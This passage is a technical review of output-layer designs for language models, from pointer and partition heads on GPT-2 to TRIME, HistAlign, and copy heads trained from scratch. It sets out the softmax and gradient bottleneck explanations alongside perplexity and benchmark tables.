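A standard head uses one vector for all tokens, so the exponent is zero and the two products are equal. An exponent of 4.4 is enough to give *king* and *woman* 0.45 each and the other two 0.05 each. The partition avoids the parallelogram constraint by giving higher probability to words that occur in the context, regardless of their meaning.

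The reranker partition applies the same idea to tokens that are already likely. The full combination uses it twice, for the top 100 and the top 20 tokens, and adds the pointer's term for tokens in the context:

$$z_v = \begin{cases} f_C \cdot w_v + f_P \cdot \bar{e}_v & \text{if } v \text{ occurs in the context} \\ f_{1} \cdot w_v & \text{if } v \text{ is among the top 20} \\ f_{2} \cdot w_v & \text{if } v \text{ is among the top 100} \\ f_V \cdot w_v & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

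The first line that applies to a token sets its logit. As before, ē<sub>v</sub> is the average of the projected states stored for v.

### GPT-2 with a new output layer

Chang and colleagues continued training GPT-2 Small for one pass through their data and GPT-2 Medium for 0.4 passes, on sequences of 200 tokens from Wikipedia and OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. They initialized the new matrices so that each modified head initially made almost the same predictions as the original. The table shows test perplexities on Wikipedia. "Extended input" means the head also receives the second vector that Chang and McCallum computed from neighbouring hidden states. Parameter counts (in millions) and times per batch (in milliseconds) are for GPT-2 Small.

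| Head | Parameters | Time | Perplexity, Small | Perplexity, Medium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 125.0 | 82.9 | 24.28 | 20.12 |
| Standard, extended input | 130.9 | 85.6 | 24.08 | 20.07 |
| Mixture of softmaxes | 126.2 | 130.2 | 24.10 | 19.95 |
| Mixture of softmaxes, extended input | 133.3 | 133.2 | 23.82 | 19.86 |
| Pointer sentinel | 126.2 | 94.1 | 23.79 | 19.95 |
| Reranker partition, extended input | 133.3 | 101.1 | 23.93 | 19.89 |
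| Pointer of Chang and colleagues, extended input | 133.3 | 99.1 | 23.66 | 19.90 |
| Context partition, extended input | 132.1 | 94.8 | 23.56 | 19.83 |
| Pointer sentinel, extended input | 133.3 | 98.0 | 23.53 | 19.87 |
| Pointer-generator, extended input | 133.3 | 111.2 | 23.43 | 19.89 |
| Full combination, extended input | 136.8 | 119.9 | 23.42 | 19.71 |

The full combination lowers perplexity by 3.5% in GPT-2 Small and by 2.0% in GPT-2 Medium. The context partition alone gives most of this improvement and makes GPT-2 Small 14% slower, compared with 45% for the full combination and 61% for the enhanced mixture of softmaxes. On OpenWebText, the full combination lowers GPT-2 Small's perplexity from 18.96 to 18.43. Replacing the standard softmax with a mixture lowers Wikipedia perplexity slightly further, to 23.29, but takes twice as long to run as the standard head.

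Another experiment estimated how much room for improvement remained. A word-by-word reranker appended the 100 most likely words to the context and ran the network on them, giving each candidate its own embedding for that context. This lowered validation perplexity from 29.33 to 28.89. The full combination reached 28.46, and adding the reranker to it lowered that to 28.40. The reranker took at least ten times as long to train.

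### What the near-tie shows

Pointers look up stored states and also score context words with something other than the usual product of h and W. The context partition changes only the scoring, yet its perplexity of 23.56 falls in the middle of the pointers' range of 23.43 to 23.66. Chang and colleagues infer that the lookup contributes little on top of self-attention, and that pointers help mainly because they break the softmax bottleneck. They also cite the pointer sentinel's improvement from 23.79 to 23.53 with the extended input. But the extended input lowered the standard head's perplexity by almost as much, 0.20. It can't raise that head's rank limit, because a matrix shrinks the longer vector back to 768 numbers before it is multiplied by W.

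The near-tie is good evidence that the lookup is not the main source of the gain. But the gain could come from the new heads' extra parameters rather than from lifting the limit.

Chang and colleagues checked whether extra parameters explained the gain by plotting loss against the logarithm of model size. Their designs' loss stayed clearly below that of the mixture of softmaxes and slightly below that of a pointer baseline. The table allows a similar check. From GPT-2 Small to Medium, the standard head's loss falls by 0.188 while the number of parameters grows 2.85-fold. On a straight line between these two points, a model with 130.9 million parameters would have a perplexity of 24.08, the same as the standard head reached with the extended input. The context partition adds a matrix with 1.2 million entries. On the line, that many extra parameters would lower perplexity by 0.04, but it actually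 fell by 0.52, so extra parameters can't explain the improvement.

Continued training by itself can't explain it either, because all the heads started from the same pretrained network. It may, however, have favoured the partition over the pointer. The partition started with two useful copies of the old scoring vector, while the pointer's scores started near zero and had to develop from nothing. The tie might therefore say less about what a pointer can do than about how much it learned on top of a finished network. (When Godey and Artzi trained small models from scratch, their copy mechanism outperformed the partitions.)

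### A preference for repeated words

A word that has appeared in a text is likely to appear again, so any head that raises the probability of context words should predict better, whether or not the standard head has a harmful limit. The partition makes it easy to raise the probability of these words.

These two explanations overlap. To favour all context words equally, a standard head would have to single them out with one vector of 768 numbers. By the rough formula for random embeddings, GPT-2 Small can do this for about 34 tokens, and a 200-token sequence usually contains more distinct tokens than that. So a standard head can't fully express this preference. Any head that favours context words also relaxes the parallelogram's constraint, as the equation for *king* and *woman* shows.

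The Ambiguous Template task separates the two better, because the parallelogram limits only the diagonal pairs, whereas both words appear in the context for diagonal and edge pairs. The table gives the perplexities Chang and colleagues measured with GPT-2 Small, using the extended input throughout.

| Word group | Standard, diagonal | Partition, diagonal | Standard, edge | Partition, edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
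| Capitals of common countries | 3.36 | 2.19 | 2.61 | 2.13 |
| Capitals of the world | 1.94 | 1.62 | 1.90 | 1.63 |
| Cities in US states | 2.32 | 1.87 | 2.21 | 1.88 |
| Family and gender words | 3.09 | 2.17 | 2.49 | 2.07 |

With the partition, diagonals are barely harder than edges, as the theory predicts. But the partition also helps a lot on edges, where the parallelogram imposes no cap. Measured in loss, the gain on edges is about half the gain on diagonals for common capitals and family words, and at least three-quarters for the other two groups. So a large part of the improvement comes from the information that the answer is in the context. On ordinary text, the split is unknown because nobody knows the true distributions. Chang and colleagues say they can't measure how much of their Wikipedia gain comes from ambiguous contexts.

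### Names and summaries

Chang and colleagues also tested whether better probabilities change the text that a model writes. They had GPT-2 Small continue Wikipedia passages for 50 words and used ROUGE-1 to measure the overlap with the actual continuation. Over all words, the full combination barely differed from the standard head with the extended input (23.05 against 22.90). Over proper nouns alone, the overlap rose from 7.49 to 8.16, and the overlap with the names in the context rose from 14.84 to 17.92. The total number of names hardly changed, so the model chose the right ones more often. The pointer sentinel also scored 8.16 on proper nouns but produced more names overall.

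For summarization, they fine-tuned four encoder-decoder models on news, stories and dialogue. Words from the input document got their own partition and pointer. FactCC uses a classifier to score whether a summary agrees with its source, and MAUVE compares the distribution of generated texts with that of human ones. Higher is better for both. Each cell gives the standard head's score, then the combined design's.

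| Model | Parameters (millions) | FactCC, CNN/DailyMail news | FactCC, XSum news | MAUVE, BookSum stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-Small | 61 | 0.462 → 0.481 | 0.254 → 0.273 | 0.328 → 0.418 |
| BART Base | 140 | 0.479 → 0.483 | 0.241 → 0.242 | 0.404 → 0.467 |
| T5-Base | 224 | 0.478 → 0.487 | 0.249 → 0.260 | 0.467 → 0.549 |
| BART Large | 407 | 0.495 → 0.500 | 0.263 → 0.248 | 0.461 → 0.467 |

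The gains were largest in the smallest model, and the largest model got worse on XSum. Chang and colleagues suggest that more unwanted words lie between the right ones in a smaller embedding space. A smaller network is probably also worse at copying through self-attention, which would give the same pattern. Chang and colleagues think stories benefited most because a name like *John* means something different in each story, while a name like *Obama* means the same in every news article. On the BookSum stories, CopyNet and the pointer sentinel did better than the combined design in both BART models, so the partitions were not always the best choice. Chang and colleagues' only evidence on a much larger model was the probe of GPT-3.5.

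### What a local memory adds in TRIME

TRIME trains its cache together with the network. With local memory, it lowered perplexity on WikiText-103 from 18.70 to 17.76. Zhong and colleagues broke down the gain by word frequency on the development text, where it came entirely from the less frequent words. Perplexity fell from 240 to 198 for the rarest words, which occur at most ten times, but rose slightly, from 3.35 to 3.47, for words with more than 10,000 occurrences. TRIME also helped on unfamiliar text, lowering perplexity from 53.98 to 49.25 for a model trained on Wikipedia and tested on books.

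The advantage depends on how much text there is to copy from. With segments of 150 tokens, a model with 150 million parameters improved only from 25.87 to 25.60. Zhong and colleagues varied the segment length in a tiny model with 7 million parameters and d = 128, and measured perplexity on the development text:

| Segment length | Standard | Cache attached afterwards | TRIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 81.40 | 75.10 | 71.82 |
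| 512 | 81.15 | 71.29 | 63.22 |
| 3,072 | 82.70 | 67.45 | 54.89 |

TRIME lowers this model's perplexity by a third at the longest setting, far more than it lowers the large model's. One possible reason is a tight bottleneck. The vocabulary has about 270,000 words, and a full W would need 35 million entries, five times as many as the whole model has, so most words must have embeddings with far fewer than 128 numbers. But the standard model's perplexity did not improve when its segments became 20 times longer, so its self-attention evidently made little use of distant text, and the cache made up for that.

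A character-level experiment gives the clearest sign that local memory does something besides lifting the rank limit. On Enwik8, a text of 100 million characters, the vocabulary has 256 entries and the model has d = 512, so a softmax head can produce any distribution. TRIME still lowered the loss from 1.16 to 1.12 bits per character with local memory alone, whereas the mixture of softmaxes brought no gain in a similar control by Yang and colleagues. At least this part of copying's benefit must therefore have another source, such as a more direct way to reuse earlier text or a better training signal.

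### Irrelevant words in the cache

Wan and colleagues found that irrelevant words such as *to* and *jester* can still score high in the cache even after training with TRIME. The usual loss depends only on the final probability of the correct token, so if the softmax head already predicts that token well, training does little to improve the cache.

Their method, HistAlign, adds a loss that acts on the cache directly. For each position t, it sorts the tokens stored from the context by the cosine similarity between their embeddings and that of the correct next token. Stored copies of the correct token come first. If the correct token is *housing*, for example, *accommodations* ranks above *children*. Every copy of the correct token then forms a pair with every different token further down the list. If the copy is at place i and the other token at place j, the pair adds the penalty

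$$\max\{0,\ \lambda(j-i) - (s_i - s_j)\}$$

to the loss, where s<sub>i</sub> is the scaled dot product between the current hidden state and the state stored for place i. Each copy of the correct token must score higher than every other stored token, by a margin that grows with the distance between them in the list. With λ = 0.001, a token 100 places further down has to score at least 0.1 lower. The full training loss is the ordinary cross-entropy plus this loss times a constant, usually 1.

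Wan and colleagues want the cache to suggest a reasonable alternative when the correct token is missing from the context, but the ranking loss is zero in that case because there are no pairs to rank. The model can learn about similar tokens only from positions where the correct token did occur, where the loss requires larger margins for less similar tokens.

On the Ambiguous Template task, they measured how accurately the full model and the cache alone each placed the two correct words in the top two predictions. They also estimated the rank of the log-probabilities over 4,750 contexts.

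| Model | Training | Full model | Cache alone | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small (d = 768) | Standard | 50.0% | 0.0% | 762 |
| | TRIME | 46.4% | 0.0% | 836 |
| | HistAlign | 63.5% | 58.6% | 854 |
| GPT-2 Large (d = 1,280) | Standard | 75.4% | 0.05% | 1,280 |
| | TRIME | 77.4% | 0.1% | 1,377 |
| | HistAlign | 82.2% | 82.2% | 1,377 |

These results confirm that the cache raises the rank above d. They also show that a higher rank does not guarantee better performance. In GPT-2 Small, TRIME raised the rank above d but did slightly worse than standard training. In GPT-2 Large, TRIME and HistAlign had the same rank, but HistAlign was nearly five points more accurate because its ranking loss trained the cache to pick the right words.

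The standard head also solved the task in a larger model. Wan and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters and d = 4,096, and it reached 100% without any cache. The rank of its log-probabilities was 3,332. They take this as a sign that the bottleneck persists, since d still bounds the rank. But the measured rank is below d, and the model made no errors, so the bound had no visible effect on this task. In this model, TRIME's cache alone still scored 0%, and HistAlign's scored 100%.

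### HistAlign on stories, summaries and tables

In the story test, GPT-2 continued prompts for up to 256 tokens. Wan and colleagues measured coherence as the similarity between sentence embeddings of the prompt and the continuation. GPT-2 Small scored 53.8 with standard training, 57.6 with TRIME and 61.3 with HistAlign. GPT-2 Large scored 52.4, 53.1 and 53.5 respectively, so the gains over standard training nearly disappeared. This measure may favour a model that just repeats words from the prompt. Human ratings are better evidence, and raters found HistAlign's continuation more coherent than TRIME's in 48% of comparisons and less coherent in 20%, with the rest tied. The raters did not compare either method with standard training.

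For summarization, the cache holds the encoder's states and the input tokens at the same positions, which effectively makes it a pointer. On XSum, HistAlign raised the share of named entities in BART Large's summaries that also appear in the article from 72.7% to 75.7%. DAE, an error measure, fell from 68.0 to 63.2. Overlap with the reference summaries fell slightly, which Wan and colleagues attribute to made-up details in the references themselves. Human raters judged 26% of HistAlign's summaries faithful to the article, compared with 19% for standard BART and 20% for TRIME. Differences in how informative the summaries were were not statistically significant.

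The effects were small on LogicNLG, where the model describes the contents of a table. Three of four measures of factual accuracy improved by 0.2 to 1.7 points, and the fourth fell by 0.3 points.

A well-trained cache can thus make a fine-tuned model stick more closely to its source. This could happen even if the softmax bottleneck didn't cause the earlier errors, because the ranking loss also trains the hidden states to recognize earlier contexts that had the same next token. Training GPT-2 Large on stories also took longer with HistAlign, at 11.5 hours compared with 6 for standard training and 7 for TRIME.

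### Rival explanations for external memory

Researchers have tested the causes of such gains more systematically for external memory. Khandelwal and colleagues concluded from the gains of their nearest-neighbour model that judging the similarity of two texts is easier than predicting the next word. *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?* (2023) replaces the components of such a model one at a time. One of its hypotheses was that the gains come from a higher rank, because the store contains about 5,000 times as many vectors as W.

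The choice of stored vector mattered more than the rank. Storing vectors from the last attention layer lowered perplexity on WikiText-103 from 21.75 to 19.10, while storing the usual hidden states h, compared in the same way, lowered it only to 21.10. Both stores lift the rank limit, so most of the gain must come from comparing contexts through a second representation.

The researchers also gave each token several learned embeddings in the second output table that replaced the store, to raise the table's capacity. With vectors from the attention layer, perplexity rose from 20.35 with one embedding per token to 20.70 with nine. With h, it fell only from 20.69 to 20.57. A mixture of softmaxes reached 20.72 at best. These results are evidence against the rank explanation but don't refute it. The researchers suspect that each token's embeddings ended up close together, which would have added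 little capacity.

Other rival explanations also failed:

- **Memorization.** The store might simply remember the training text. But averaging the model with a copy that had learned the training text almost perfectly left perplexity at 21.73.
- **Concentration on a few tokens.** The store gives probability to a small number of tokens. Cutting off the unlikely tokens of the standard head's distribution did not help. Restricting the head to the tokens that the store retrieved lowered perplexity by at most 0.5.
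- **Averaging two models.** A second model with different starting weights lowered perplexity to 18.94, slightly more than the store did. But adding the store to groups of up to three models helped more than adding another model, so the store contributes something else as well.

Surprisingly, approximate search contributed to the gain. With squared distance as the similarity measure, perplexity was 19.74 with exact search and 19.17 with approximate search. The proposed explanation is that the search errors act as regularization, because the store holds the same text that the model was trained on. Perplexity also fell almost linearly as the store held a larger share of that text, an effect that trained embeddings did not reproduce.

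These findings apply only partly to local memory, because the current context is new to the model and there is no training text to overfit. But TRIME also compares contexts using a vector other than h, so some of its gain may come from that second vector. Neither Zhong and colleagues nor Wan and colleagues ran a control that gives the softmax head the same vector without a cache. The closest test is the extended input used by Chang and colleagues, which accounts for 0.20 of the full combination's 0.86 gain on Wikipedia.

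## The output layer as an obstacle to learning, and copy heads trained from the start

Chang et al. and Wan et al. added copying to GPT-2, BART and T5 after those models had been pretrained with a standard head. The order may matter, because the head limits the predictions the finished model can make and also determines which gradients reach the layers below during training. Godey and Artzi argue that copying helps mainly by getting around the head's effect on training.

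### Errors on the way back

Training adjusts the network in response to errors in the predicted probabilities. The error of the correct token is its probability minus 1, and the error of any other token is simply its probability. These V errors form a vector e, which is the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits. To find out how h should change, the training program multiplies e by the transposed output embedding matrix:

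$$\nabla_h \ell = W^\top e$$

The result has d numbers, and all the layers below the head learn from these alone.

In the toy model, the context "She brewed a pot of" gave *tea*, *coffee* and *soup* probabilities of 0.705, 0.259 and 0.035. If the next token is *tea*, the errors are −0.295, 0.259 and 0.035. The most direct correction would raise the logit of *tea*, lower *coffee* nearly as much and lower *soup* slightly. But the gradient with respect to h is Wᵀe, or (−0.330, 0.295), and moving h by the opposite amount, (0.330, −0.295), changes the three logits by 0.330, −0.295 and −0.625. *Soup* falls furthest although its error was the smallest, because with this W the logit of *soup* always equals that of *coffee* minus that of *tea*.

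The vector e is the sum of two perpendicular parts. The first is a change in the logits that some change in h can produce. The second is a multiple of (1, −1, 1), which Wᵀ maps to zero. In this example, the second part is 76% as long as e.

In real models, the lost part of the gradient is nearly as long as the full gradient. Godey and Artzi put it at 95 to 99% of the full length for GPT-2, Pythia, Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen 3 in *Gradient Bottleneck*, the notes to a set of test models that they released in 2026. The surviving part has 14 to 31% of the full length, not 1 to 5%, because the two parts are perpendicular and their lengths combine like the sides of a right triangle. This agrees with the cosine similarity of 0.1 to 0.3 that they measured between the full gradient and the surviving part.

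They also found that a trained head preserves about as much of the length as a random projection of the same rank, which keeps a fraction of roughly √(d/V). That fraction is 11% for a model with d = 576 and V = 49,152, and 21% for Kimi K3.

Heads such as the mixture of softmaxes don't change this. They can raise the rank of the log-probabilities, but they still use one output matrix for all contexts, and their corrections pass through a vector that is much shorter than the vocabulary.

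The compression does not necessarily harm learning. Wᵀe is the exact gradient for h, so it gives the direction in which moving h lowers the loss fastest under the current W. The part of e that it omits describes logit changes that no h could produce. That part still trains W, whose gradient, ehᵀ, uses all V errors. Murugan (2026), in *Does the LM Head Create a Harmful Gradient Bottleneck?*, argues on these grounds that the model as a whole loses nothing. When Murugan removed this part from the updates to W in a tiny byte-level model, the validation loss rose from 2.262 to 2.887, so ordinary training does use it.

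This is a reason to doubt the word "lost", but it doesn't settle the question. As in the *soup* example, the corrections that reach h can also change the scores of tokens that had little to do with the error, and training may need extra steps to undo those changes.

### Eight output ranks

To measure the harm, Godey and Artzi trained eight models of about 2 billion parameters that differ only in the head. Each has six layers, hidden states of 4,096 numbers and a vocabulary of 49,152, and was trained on 11 billion tokens of web text. The head replaces W with the product of a V-by-r matrix and an r-by-4,096 matrix, so only r directions connect the network to the vocabulary. The rank r doubles from one model to the next, from 32 to 4,096. Training with r = 32 converged up to 16 times more slowly than with r = 4,096, and the models with lower ranks also had higher validation loss and did worse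 on tests of knowledge and reasoning.

The notes attribute the whole difference to the gradient, since the network below the head is the same in all eight models. But r also limits the predictions. With r = 32, the log-probabilities have rank at most 33, and by the threshold of Zucchet and colleagues, there are sets of 17 tokens among which even the best possible embeddings can't split probability evenly. Godey and Artzi discount this limit partly because two dimensions are enough, in principle, to set the probability of the top token, but the loss also depends on the tokens below it.

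Murugan separated the two effects in much smaller models. One version computes the logits and updates W as usual, but sends the network a gradient calculated from a rank-r approximation of W, rescaled to its usual size. The other version uses a low-rank head for both the forward and backward passes, as in the 2-billion-parameter models. The table shows how much each version raised the validation loss compared with ordinary training, averaged over five random seeds.

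| Model | Rank kept | Low rank in the backward pass only | Low-rank head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-level, d = 32 | 16 | 0.063 | 0.144 |
| Byte-level, d = 32 | 8 | 0.080 | 0.183 |
| Byte-level, d = 32 | 4 | 0.202 | 0.293 |
| V = 8,192, d = 96 | 48 | 0.059 | 0.180 |

The backward restriction alone causes between a third and two-thirds of the damage, so experiments with low-rank heads overstate the effect of the gradient, though the effect does exist. It is also the less certain of the two effects in the larger model, where leaving out the seed that Murugan had used to choose learning rates widened the interval for the backward-only penalty to include zero.

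These models are much smaller and weaker than the ones they are meant to explain. The larger has 2.26 million parameters, about a thousandth of the size of Godey and Artzi's, and reached a final perplexity of about 390. Removing directions that h can follow also doesn't show that a network would benefit from receiving the ones h can't follow. Murugan tried to supply those too, through random matrices, matrices that adapted to recent errors, and additional routes into earlier layers, but none of these methods reliably beat ordinary training with a well-chosen learning rate.

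### One repeated symbol

Godey and Artzi designed the artificial language *SpamLang* as the simplest possible case. Each sequence repeats one symbol, drawn at random from the vocabulary, so after the first token a model only has to predict the same token again. A standard head can express this, since h only has to favour one token at a time, but models with a large vocabulary fail to learn it. In their experiments, a standard transformer with d = 576 and a vocabulary of 512,000 reached an accuracy of only 34%. They attribute this to the gradient, which has to carry information about hundreds of thousands of tokens to the network in only 576 numbers.

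Murugan points to a simpler cause. A sequence of 64 tokens contains 64 predictions but only one symbol, so each symbol appears in fewer sequences when the vocabulary is larger. In the original experiment's largest setting, with 41 million tokens and 131,072 symbols, each symbol appeared in about 4.9 sequences on average.

Murugan tested this with a small model that had to learn which symbol always follows each symbol. With 128 training positions per symbol, the model reached 100% when each position was in a separate sequence, but 26.6% when they were packed into two sequences of 64. But these pairs have to be memorized symbol by symbol, whereas "repeat the last token" is a single rule. A transformer that uses the same table for its input and output embeddings, as Godey and Artzi's smaller models do, could in principle apply that rule even to symbols it has hardly seen. The number of sequences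 per symbol is a serious confound in SpamLang, though it may not explain the whole failure.

Another of Murugan's controls changes V without changing the text. Adding output classes that are never correct, which raised V from 256 to as many as 4,096, barely changed the loss of a byte-level model with d = 32 (2.264 against 2.259). The model soon gives these classes almost no probability, so they contribute almost nothing to e, whereas every token in a real vocabulary is sometimes correct.

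### A copy head with a gate and a way back

If the output matrix compresses the training signal because it has so many rows, an output layer with fewer rows should compress it less. Godey and Artzi used this idea in their Copy-Paste Language Models, presented in October 2026. They add a pointer to a standard transformer and train the two together from the first step.

The pointer resembles one more self-attention layer. It multiplies the current hidden state by a learned matrix W<sub>Q</sub> to get a query, and every hidden state up to and including the current one by another matrix W<sub>K</sub> to get keys. The score of position τ is

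$$\frac{W_K h_\tau \cdot W_Q h_t}{\sqrt{d}}$$

As in the pointer sentinel, a softmax turns the scores into weights, and each position stands for its own token.

Two numbers set the share of the copy distribution. The first, c, comes from the softmax head. The head gets one additional row in W for a dummy *copy token*, which is never a correct answer, and c is the probability that the head gives it. The second comes from the pointer, which has an extra learned key, the *sink*, that stands for no position. If the pointer gives the sink a weight of s, the model returns that share to the softmax head:

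$$p(v) = (1-g)\,p_{head}(v) + g\,p_{copy}(v), \qquad g = c\,(1-s)$$

Here p<sub>head</sub> is the head's distribution over the real vocabulary, without the copy token. Suppose that in the jester's sentence the head gives *king*, *woman*, *man* and *queen* 0.25 each, c is 0.8, s is 0.25, and the pointer splits its weight evenly between *king* and *woman*. The gate is then 0.6, so *king* and *woman* get 0.4 each and the other two get 0.1 each. Training uses only the ordinary loss on p(v), without labels for when to copy.

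The sink resembles the sentinel of Merity and colleagues, but the sentinel alone decided how much to copy. Having the softmax head announce c first saves work. A model that writes by sampling needs the pointer only when it draws the copy token. A model that always picks the most likely token can skip the pointer whenever the head's top two probabilities, p₁ and p₂, satisfy

$$(1-c)(p_1 - p_2) \ge c$$

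because copying could not then change the winner. With c = 0.1, a lead of about 0.11 is enough.

In the backward pass, the keys take the place of W. The key matrix has one row for each position so far, at most a few thousand, compared with one for each of 49,152 tokens in W. In a model with d = 576, the softmax head lost more than 99% of the gradient norm, while the copy head preserved up to 85% at early positions. Errors from the copy head also reach earlier hidden states directly through their keys, whereas errors from a standard head must first pass through the current state and then self-attention.

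The copy head solves SpamLang at every vocabulary size up to 512,000, which Godey and Artzi take as support for the gradient explanation. This success is expected, because every position in a SpamLang sequence holds the right symbol. The copy distribution is therefore correct however the head weights the positions, and the model only has to learn to open the gate. Neither matrix has to carry information about individual symbols. The result shows that copying gets around the difficulty, but not whether the difficulty came from the gradient or from seeing each symbol too rarely.

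### Pretraining from scratch

Godey and Artzi trained pairs of models with identical settings, one with the copy head and one without, on web text from FineWeb-Edu. They trained the models with 135 million and 360 million parameters on 20 billion tokens, and those with 1.7 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens. Some models used full attention, in others every layer could attend only to the last 256 tokens, and hybrid models alternated between the two kinds of layer.

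The table gives perplexity on FineWeb-Edu. The figures for the smaller models are averages over three random seeds.

| Attention | 135M, standard | 135M, copy head | 1.7B, standard | 1.7B, copy head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 16.33 | 15.83 | 9.17 | 9.06 |
| Hybrid | 16.37 | 15.84 | 9.20 | 9.06 |
| Window of 256 tokens | 16.89 | 16.02 | 9.65 | 9.24 |

Runs that differed only in the seed had a standard deviation of 0.02 to 0.04, so gains of 0.5 or more in the small models are well outside chance. The full-attention and hybrid models could already access every token in the context, so the copy head did not help them by giving them access to more tokens.

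The gain on this text shrinks as models grow. With full attention, the copy head lowers the loss by 0.031 nats (natural-log units) per token at 135 million parameters and by about 0.012 at 1.7 billion. The comparison is rough, because the large models were evaluated on only 100 documents and trained on ten times as much text. Still, a larger standard model evidently recovers part of the difference without a copy head. The large models gained more on PDF documents, a kind of text not used in training, where the copy head lowered perplexity by between 0.5 and 1.5 points.

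The 1.7-billion-parameter models with the copy head trained to the final loss of their standard counterparts 1.25 times faster with full or hybrid attention and twice as fast with windowed attention. The head also cut the record time by 11.3% in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible.

The copy head raised the large models' scores on seven standard tests by 0.4 to 0.9 percentage points on average. Most of this gain came from LAMBADA, where the missing word often occurs earlier in the passage and accuracy rose by 2.5 to 4 points. On an easy science test, two of the three large models did worse with the copy head, one by nearly 3 points. The differences grew after further training on example conversations. The share of GSM8K school maths problems solved in at least one of four attempts rose from 28.9% to 33.1% with full attention,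 and from 18.6% to 25.2% with attention limited to a window. Solutions to such problems repeat the same numbers many times, so one would expect copying to help.

### Older designs trained from scratch

Godey and Artzi acknowledge that the pointer itself is not new. When they compared output layers in the 135-million-parameter model, the copy token did only slightly better than the older gates, while the partitions did much worse. These results are validation perplexities from one seed.

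| Head | Full attention | Window of 256 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 16.34 | 16.88 |
| Reranker partition | 16.58 | 17.12 |
| Context partition, pointer and reranker | 16.33 | 16.62 |
| Context partition | 16.25 | 16.71 |
| Pointer of Chang and colleagues | 16.19 | 16.54 |
| Context partition and pointer | 16.19 | 16.53 |
| Sigmoid gate | 15.94 | 16.20 |
| Shared softmax | 15.88 | 16.09 |
| Copy token, no sink | 15.87 | 16.10 |
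| Copy token and sink | 15.85 | 16.02 |

The sink helps mainly in models with short windows. It lowered perplexity by about 0.3 with a window of 32 tokens and made no difference at 512 tokens or more. Godey and Artzi suggest that a short window gives the network less information about whether the next token is in the context, so the network opens the gate by mistake more often.

The context partition did about as well as the pointers in GPT-2, but when trained from scratch it gets less than a fifth of the copy head's gain (0.09 of 0.49 points). Godey and Artzi think that a head added late can't fully undo the standard head's effect on the network, which would explain why the pointers showed no advantage in 2023. They also note that the partitions have no gate.

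The comparison isn't exact, because Godey and Artzi left out the extended input and one of the two rerankers, and gave the pointer's matrices larger initial values so that the pointer would become active within the shorter training.

### Induction heads and long contexts

Standard transformers learn to copy inside the network, using attention heads called *induction heads*. If the current token occurred earlier in the context, an induction head attends to the token that followed it and makes the model more likely to predict that token next.

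To count induction heads, Godey and Artzi gave the 1.7-billion-parameter models a string of random tokens followed by an exact repetition. They counted a head as an induction head if it placed, on average, more than 0.3 of its attention on the token that had followed the earlier occurrence. With 128 tokens in total, the standard models had 13 to 15 induction heads and the models with a copy head had 4. Even so, the full-attention and hybrid models with a copy head predicted the repeated half almost perfectly at every length. The full-attention standard model got worse as the distance grew, and with 2,048 tokens its loss on the repeated half was 13.8, higher than the 10.8 it would have had by giving every token in the vocabulary equal probability.

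So the copy head does a job that the rest of the network would otherwise have to do, and does it better. In the 1.7-billion-parameter model, its two matrices add only 0.5% to the parameters and slow training by 3%. On untrained models with 9 and 30 billion parameters, built only to measure overhead, training speed differed by less than 1%. Generating text takes 1 to 4% longer per token, mostly because the program has to read the stored keys from memory.

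Godey and Artzi then hid a seven-digit number at various depths in filler text and asked the large models to repeat it. All of the models had trained on sequences of 4,096 tokens, and the test used sequences of up to 64,000. The table gives the share of correct answers over all lengths and depths.

| Attention | Standard | Copy head |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 49.7% | 54.8% |
| Hybrid | 58.2% | 83.6% |
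| Window of 256 tokens | 14.3% | 99.4% |

The standard model with a window finds the number only if it is among the last 256 tokens. With the copy head, which has no window, the same network finds it nearly everywhere.

With full attention, the copy head raised accuracy from 48% to 84% at 8,000 tokens, but at 16,000 tokens and above both full-attention models failed completely, even with a standard adjustment of the position information for longer inputs. When a network trained on at most 4,096 positions attends to 16,000, it evidently produces states that the pointer can no longer use. The windowed network avoids this problem because none of its layers attends more than 256 tokens back.

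The copy head can also be a model's only access to a text. Godey and Artzi fine-tuned the large models to answer questions from a set of documents, then processed each document separately so that only the copy head, and not the network's attention, could reach the documents during answering. With 500 irrelevant documents mixed in, the models gave the exact answer to 34 to 38% of the questions. This matched or beat every model that could see all the documents, with a store 50 times smaller than a full-attention model's. Standard models that could reach the documents only through the last layer's keys and values scored 14%, no better than without any documents.

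### Where the gain comes from

These results don't show why copying helps. Godey and Artzi propose that the copy head gives the network a second, less compressed training signal. The older explanation, from Wan and colleagues and Chang and colleagues, is that copying lets the model produce distributions that a softmax head can't.

In the most direct test, Godey and Artzi blocked the gradient from the copy head into the network, using one seed of the 135-million-parameter model. The copy head still contributed to every prediction, and its own matrices were still trained, but the network received gradients only through the softmax head.

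| Model | Validation loss (nats) | Reduction | Average gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2.794 | | |
| Copy head | 2.763 | 0.031 | 0.091 |
| Copy head, gradient blocked | 2.786 | 0.008 | 0.036 |

Blocking the gradient leaves about a quarter of the gain. The blocked version's lead over the standard model was larger early in training (0.029 nats after 1 billion tokens), but it faded, and the model learned to keep its gate nearly closed. Consistent with this, attaching a neural cache to the finished 1.7-billion-parameter model brought no gain.

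The experiment shows that the network has to adapt to the copy head, and that attaching one to fixed states captures only a small part of the benefit. It doesn't show that a quarter of the benefit comes from greater expressive power and three quarters from the gradient, because blocking the gradient also limits what the copy head can express. A pointer can produce the right distribution only if the hidden states mark the right positions, and a network that gets no gradient from the pointer isn't trained to mark them. Any component that depends on the network adapting to it would fail in the same way, whether or not W had compressed anything.

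Tokens that the model doesn't copy provide better evidence for the gradient explanation. Godey and Artzi sorted the tokens of the validation text by the probability c of the copy token. The models with a copy head had a lower loss in every group, including tokens with c close to zero, where the prediction comes almost entirely from the softmax head. They conclude that the network itself is better trained.

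That is plausible, but other mechanisms would have the same result. The network needs fewer induction heads, which leaves more capacity for everything else. The softmax head also no longer has to handle the words that the pointer copies, so its embeddings can specialize in the other words.

In another control, Godey and Artzi removed the bottleneck by training models that predict single bytes, with V = 257 and d = 576. A head of that shape can produce every distribution, and no part of the gradient is lost in backpropagation through it. The model with a copy head did no better than the standard model, with a loss of 0.6918 nats per byte against 0.6908, although it copied slightly more than the token model with a copy head (an average gate of 0.11 against 0.09).

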